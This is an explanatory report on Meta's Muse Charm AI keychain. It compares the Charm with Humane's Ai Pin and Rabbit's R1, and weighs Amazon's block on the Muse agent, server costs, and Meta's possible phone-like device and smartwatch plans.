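This explanation applies much less to the Charm. Mark Gurman's test device ordered food and booked a haircut, the kind of errands Rabbit had promised. Muse still makes mistakes, but a Charm owner can reasonably expect it to finish an ordinary task.

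Connections to other services have also improved, but a website may still block an agent that can use it. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). The company had first asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant altogether. It is unclear whether the block was still in place when the Charm went on sale.

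Amazon also has a commercial reason to resist. It earns money from showing ads to people who browse its site, and an agent that goes straight to a product doesn't look at the ads. A better model can't solve this problem. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

Rabbit ran into similar blocks earlier, according to Lyu. It responded by having the agent work on the owner's computer, where the owner is already signed in and the traffic looks like any other customer's, but the task stops if the computer goes to sleep. Muse's virtual machine stays on, but websites can recognise and block it more easily.

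Other companies want to reach Meta's users, which gives Meta an advantage that Rabbit never had. After Amazon's refusal, Meta announced a partnership with the grocery service Instacart, and Duffel opened its flight bookings to Muse. A Charm owner therefore has far more working services than an R1 owner had in 2024, but Amazon, the largest online shop in the United States, is not among them.

### Slow replies and poor hardware

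A slow reply was especially annoying on the Ai Pin because the wearer had nothing to do but wait. Muse works on longer tasks in the background, so an hour's delay in booking a flight hardly matters if the owner has put the Charm away and the flight is still available.

The conversation itself still has to be quick, and Gurman's audio stuttered on weak connections, so the Charm has not fully escaped this fault.

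Meta was more cautious than Humane in its choice of hardware. The Charm has an ordinary OLED screen instead of the Ai Pin's projector, which displayed text on the user's palm, and its fingerprint sensor is a type that phone makers have used for years. The early tests don't mention overheating, which was a problem with the Ai Pin.

But they were short, and some faults take months to appear. Humane sold its charging case from November 2023 to May 2024, and the official recall came five months later. The R1's early battery trouble was easier to fix because it was mostly in the software. Rabbit says its first update improved battery performance by up to five times. Meta can also update the Charm's software, but an update can't increase the battery's capacity.

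### The cost of keeping the servers on

Humane's sales were too low to support the company, so it had to keep finding investors or a buyer. If all 7,000 remaining owners had kept paying $24 a month, the fees would have brought in about $2 million a year, part of which had to cover their cellular service.

Rabbit made more on each device but charged no subscription. Selling 100,000 R1s at $199 brings in about $20 million. Lyu puts the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the device, at 45% to 50%, which comes to at most $10 million. Rabbit had to pay its engineers and AI model suppliers out of that and the roughly $60 million it had raised. After regulations blocked a planned launch in India, some employees went on strike, saying Rabbit hadn't paid them for months. Lyu says the company has since raised more money and is stable.

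OS3 moves much of this cost to the user. It has no subscription, but users pay for the AI they use through their own account with a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Rabbit still has to run some servers, since the data for each task passes through them (Pogorelec, 2026, *Rabbit's new OS lives in the cloud and borrows your laptop*).

Meta can pay for Muse's servers with its advertising revenue, and it already runs the agent for people who use it on phones. So it would have no reason to switch Muse off even if the Charm sold as badly as the Ai Pin.

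Meta might still stop supporting the Charm. It stopped making Portal, its line of video-calling screens, in 2022, and a company of its size can drop a small product with little harm to its business. Charm owners would lose less than Humane's customers, who had to download their photos and notes before Humane deleted them. They would lose the use of a $299 device but could keep using the same agent on their phones.

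### The phone in the buyer's pocket

Lyu acknowledged the R1's biggest obstacle when he told Engadget that "no one wants to carry around two devices." In Tom's Guide's *Rabbit's next-gen AI hardware is coming next year to take on OpenAI*, he said that Rabbit had never expected people to carry the R1, even though it accepts a SIM card. Meta does expect owners to carry the Charm. It sells straps for attaching the device to a bag or keys, and the price includes a year of 5G.

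Humane tried to avoid the problem by replacing the phone, but the pin couldn't handle calls, messages, music and photographs well enough for its owner to leave the phone at home. It also worked poorly alongside the owner's phone because it had no link to it. The Charm is less ambitious. It can't make phone or video calls, as ifanr's *这个 299 美元的「钥匙扣」，可能是明年最有趣的 AI 硬件* (2026) notes, so nobody is likely to buy it as a phone replacement.

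This makes the Charm easier to build but harder to justify. Lyu also pointed out that people don't trust an AI with some tasks they do on a phone, such as banking. As long as that is true, they will keep their phones and the Charm will be a second device, which he says nobody wants.

In 2024 people asked why the R1 wasn't an app. That objection is stronger for the Charm than it was for the R1 or the Ai Pin, because Muse is already an app.

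### Whether a working agent changes the outcome

The case for optimism about the Charm is that Humane and Rabbit never delivered the products they had described. People returned a pin that couldn't set a timer, but that doesn't show much about whether they would return one that could book a haircut. Even Pierce, who told readers not to buy the Ai Pin, called it "an interesting idea". On this view, the earlier gadgets came two years too early, and the Charm is the first fair test of whether people want such a device.

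The R1's later history is the best evidence against this argument, because its agent did improve. Rabbit's *first major update of 2026* (2026) gives the example of a single request to research Tesla's share price, put the figures in Excel, write a report in Word and email it. Rabbit admitted that the agent was "not fast enough yet", but it could do far more than the R1 could in 2024. Within eight months, Rabbit had stopped making the R1 and was offering its newest agent to people who didn't own one.

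Rabbit's example isn't conclusive. The R1 had a bad reputation by then, and its maker was short of money. Lyu still defends the original bet and blames a lack of resources. Meta can afford better engineering, more partners and a longer wait for customers.

But money and better models improve Muse on every device. They don't give anyone a new reason to use it on a Charm, so the Charm's form now looks like a bigger obstacle than the quality of its AI. Rabbit's next device seems to reflect this. It is a portable computer with a good screen and a mechanical keyboard, meant for people who write software with AI, work that is awkward on a phone. The Charm specializes in short spoken requests, which phones already handle well.

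## Meta's interest in a phone-like device and watches

Meta has not announced a phone, and talk of one comes from an interview that Bloomberg published on 3 December 2026, the day the Charm reached stores. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Mark Gurman "I'd consider it" when asked whether the company might build a larger rectangular device with a screen for Muse.

According to MacRumors' *Meta Considers iPhone Rival and Revives Smartwatch Plans* (2026), he gave watching media as one reason for a bigger display and cited Apple's foldable iPhone Duo. That reason has little to do with Muse, since an agent can book a flight without a large screen, although its owner might want one to read the fare conditions. But Meta has its own interest in a bigger screen because it owns Instagram and Facebook, where people watch a lot of video.

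### One agent on many devices

Bosworth described a "constellation" of devices that would all give access to the same agent. "It's Muse at the center," he told Gurman, adding that people should use it in whatever way is convenient. Faisal reports that Bosworth has picked "2027: It's All About Muse" as the title of a memo to employees about the year ahead.

Alan Dye, Meta's chief design officer, similarly said, "We're not trying to create the singular icon." He described a broad range of products, each of which may suit one person and not another. Dye spent years at Apple, which earns about half its revenue from the iPhone. Under his approach, the Charm doesn't have to suit everyone, but Meta has more products to support and more that it might later drop.

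The established products in this range are the glasses Meta makes with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica under brands such as Ray-Ban and Oakley. Most models have cameras, microphones and speakers. The Meta Ray-Ban Display also has a small screen in one lens and comes with the Neural Band, a wristband that detects electrical signals from the muscles to let the wearer control the glasses with small finger movements.

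Meta aimed to sell 10 million wearables in the second half of 2026, according to *Meta已将其智能手表的大范围发布推迟至2027年* (2026), a newsflash from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. The Charm went on sale only in December, in limited quantities, so nearly all of those sales would have to be glasses. Horne reported that Bosworth argues for other devices on the grounds that some people would rather have something they can hold or wear on the wrist.

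Meta has developed several smartwatches, according to Bosworth, but had trouble explaining why anyone should choose its watch over those that other companies sell. He thinks Muse solves that problem. But Muse already runs on the Apple Watch and on Google's Wear OS, so a Meta watch would have to do something with Muse that those watches can't, such as starting a conversation with one press or controlling Meta's glasses.

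Bosworth also sees a place for Muse in devices for the home. "A lot of us have loaded Muse onto our old Portals," he said, referring to the video-calling screens that Meta no longer makes. This is an experiment by employees, not a product plan. Muse does its work on Meta's servers, so it can run on old devices that would be too slow for a demanding new app. Bosworth said that Muse had renewed the appeal of products that Meta once developed but never released, according to 界面's *Meta考虑开发类手机设备，以Muse AI助手为核心重构硬件产品布局* (2026).

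### Interest, reported plans and products

Gurman raised the subject, and Bosworth's answer was conditional. Many headlines made it sound firmer. MacRumors wrote of an "iPhone Rival", and *Meta sees a place for itself in phones and watches* (Diaz, 2026) said that Meta wanted to consider a phone and a smartwatch again. The Czech headline *Meta zvažuje zařízení podobné telefonu. Bude celé postavené okolo AI* (Kárník, 2026) says that the device will be built entirely around AI, although Meta hasn't confirmed that there will be a device. Shanklin's headline, *Meta won't rule out a phone-like device for Muse AI* (2026), was the most accurate.

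An executive can say they would consider a product without committing to build it. A plan reported from documents or unnamed sources is stronger evidence, because people are probably working on it, but the company can still cancel it without explanation. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta is developing an AI pendant* describes such a plan, with trials possible as early as the following year. It is unclear whether the pendant is a separate project from the Charm.

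| Device | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI glasses | On sale | Meta's own announcements |
| Muse Charm | On sale in the United States | Meta's own announcements |
| Smartwatch | Reported plan, with a wide release in 2027 | Press reports, and Bosworth's statement that Meta has built several versions |
| AI pendant | Reported plan | Press reports |
| Home device | Stated interest | Bosworth's remarks |
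| Phone-like device | Stated interest | Bosworth's answer to one question |

### The smartwatch and 2027

Reports about Meta's smartwatch conflict less than they seem to. Some say Meta has delayed the watch to 2027, others say it is reviving the watch, and one says it hasn't committed to a date.

In June 2026, Tech Times' *Meta Smartwatch Due September 23* (2026) reported that a watch code-named Malibu 2 would debut at Meta Connect. It would track the wearer's health and replace the Neural Band, so people could control their glasses without a separate wristband. Zuckerberg's surprise at the conference was the Charm. The newsflash of 20 November reported that Meta had postponed the watch's wide release to 2027, which leaves room for a smaller release first. The newsflash was probably based on The Information's *Meta Bets on $300 Muse Charm to Boost AI Hardware Business*.

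Bosworth's interview came two weeks later. Levytam (2026) wrote in *Meta Eyes Phone-Like Hardware and Revisits Smartwatch Plans* that Meta was exploring watches and larger handheld devices "without committing to a 2027 launch". Most likely, 2027 is an internal target that Meta has not publicly confirmed. It is fair to call the watch project a "revival" because years have passed since Meta dropped its first watch, but the word is misleading if it suggests that work restarted in December.

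Android Central's older report, *Meta reportedly pushes the release of new mixed-reality glasses to 2027*, can add to the confusion because it is about a different product, code-named Phoenix. An internal memo by Maher Saba, a vice president in Reality Labs, revealed the delay from 2026.

### The phone, home screens and watch that came before

In April 2013, Meta, then called Facebook, released Facebook Home, software that filled an Android phone's home screen with friends' photos and posts. The Taiwanese manufacturer HTC built a phone, the HTC First, around the software. AT&T sold it in the US for $99 with a two-year contract and cut the price to 99 cents within a month. A planned British launch never happened.

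Many people disliked Facebook Home because it covered the apps and shortcuts they had arranged. Those who liked it could install it free on several other Android phones, so they had little reason to buy the HTC First. The Charm has the same problem because the Muse app is also free.

Portal, a line of video-calling screens that Facebook began selling in November 2018, lasted longer. Its camera could follow a person around the room during a call. The launch came only months after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which was a bad time to sell people a Facebook camera for their homes. In 2022 Meta decided to sell Portal to businesses instead of households, then gave up on it altogether that November, when it was also laying off 11,000 people. Bosworth told employees that winning business customers would take too long and cost too much.

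Meta was working on its first smartwatch by 2021, and it reportedly had built-in cameras and ran on a version of Android, according to eMarketer's *Meta plans 2026 smartwatch to expand AI hardware push*. Meta shelved the watch before release in 2022 while cutting costs at Reality Labs. It also dropped a custom chip planned for the watch, Fortune (2024) reported.

Bosworth was already chief technology officer when Meta ended Portal and the watch. He now argues that Muse has removed the main objection to both. That may be true of the watch, which lacked a distinctive purpose. The argument is less convincing for Portal, because an agent with access to its owner's email and bank account gives people more reason to worry about a Meta camera at home.

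### Dependence on Apple and Google

Meta's apps reach billions of people, but mostly on phones whose software Apple or Google controls. Faisal says this subjects Meta to the two companies' rules, fees and defaults.

Gurman's Charm couldn't send iMessages because Apple's rules limit what Muse can do on an iPhone. An app can prepare a text message, but the owner has to press send, and Apple gives other companies' apps no way to read the owner's iMessages. Muse's own browser doesn't help, because iMessage has no website to sign in to.

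Apple has long taken 15% to 30% of subscriptions that people buy inside iPhone apps, which would be $3 to $6 of Meta's $20 monthly Muse plan. The iPhone's defaults also favour Apple's own assistant, since holding the side button normally opens Siri. Google likewise gives its Gemini assistant a privileged place on Android.

In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused, and Meta told investors the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion.

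A Meta watch would still have this problem because most owners would pair it with an iPhone or an Android phone. To avoid it, Meta would need to make a phone or a device that can replace one. In a 2024 lawsuit, the US Justice Department accused Apple of making rival watches work worse with iPhones, partly by limiting how their wearers can respond to messages. Apple denies that it has broken the law.

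### What a Meta phone would need

"Phone-like" could mean two different products. One is a larger Charm, with a screen big enough for video but no telephone service. Meta could build that fairly easily, using the Charm's existing operating system. It would need a bigger battery, a better way to type and enough video to watch, which Instagram could partly supply. But its owner would still be carrying a phone of about the same size that does more.

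The other product is a real phone. It would need ordinary calls, text messages and emergency calling, all of which the Charm lacks. It would also need better cameras, contactless payment and agreements with carriers in every country where Meta wanted to sell it, whereas the Charm works with one carrier in one country.

Apps would be harder to provide than any of these. People expect a phone to run their bank's app, their children's school app and the one that opens their car. Meta could get most of these apps by licensing Google's version of Android with its app store, but it would then depend on Google again. Adapting the free, open-source version of Android would give Meta more control, but it would have to persuade developers to offer their apps in a new store.

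Amazon took the second route with its Fire Phone in 2014. The phone lacked Google's apps and many popular apps from other companies. Amazon wrote off $170 million within months and stopped selling the phone the following year. The phone failed even though Amazon, like Meta now, had plenty of money and a large base of loyal customers.

Muse could make missing apps matter less. If the agent can order a taxi through a website, its owner doesn't need the taxi company's app. This is the best argument that a Meta phone could do better than Amazon's did, but it applies only to services that accept agents. Amazon's block on Muse shows that some large companies won't, and banks may be even less willing.

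A Meta phone would not solve the iMessage problem either. It would free Muse from Apple's rules, but Apple offers iMessage only on its own devices, so iPhone owners who switched would lose a service that many Americans use every day.

### Timing, and which device is likelier

Competition gives Meta a reason to talk about these devices early. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Jony Ive, the former Apple designer working with him, said they expected to have a device ready in under two years, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive and Sam Altman Discuss AI Device That's Playful, Bite Worthy* (2025). That would put it on the market by late 2027, the year Bosworth described in his memo as "all about Muse". Apple, by contrast, has postponed its own AI pendant, probably because the Apple Watch will take on the same role, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's pendant project is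 on hold despite its AI push* (2026).

If Apple has concluded that a watch can do a pendant's job, that also supports Meta's interest in a watch. eMarketer expected 79.1 million Americans, 29.4% of the population, to use a smartwatch in 2026, so many people are already used to wearing a small computer. But most of them own a watch that works well with their phone, and Meta would have to persuade them to replace it.

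A watch still looks much more likely than a phone. Meta has built several watches, and the press has reported a target year. A watch can also rely on its owner's phone for everything it lacks. The public evidence for the phone-like device is a three-word reply to a question, and Meta has shown no hardware and given no date.
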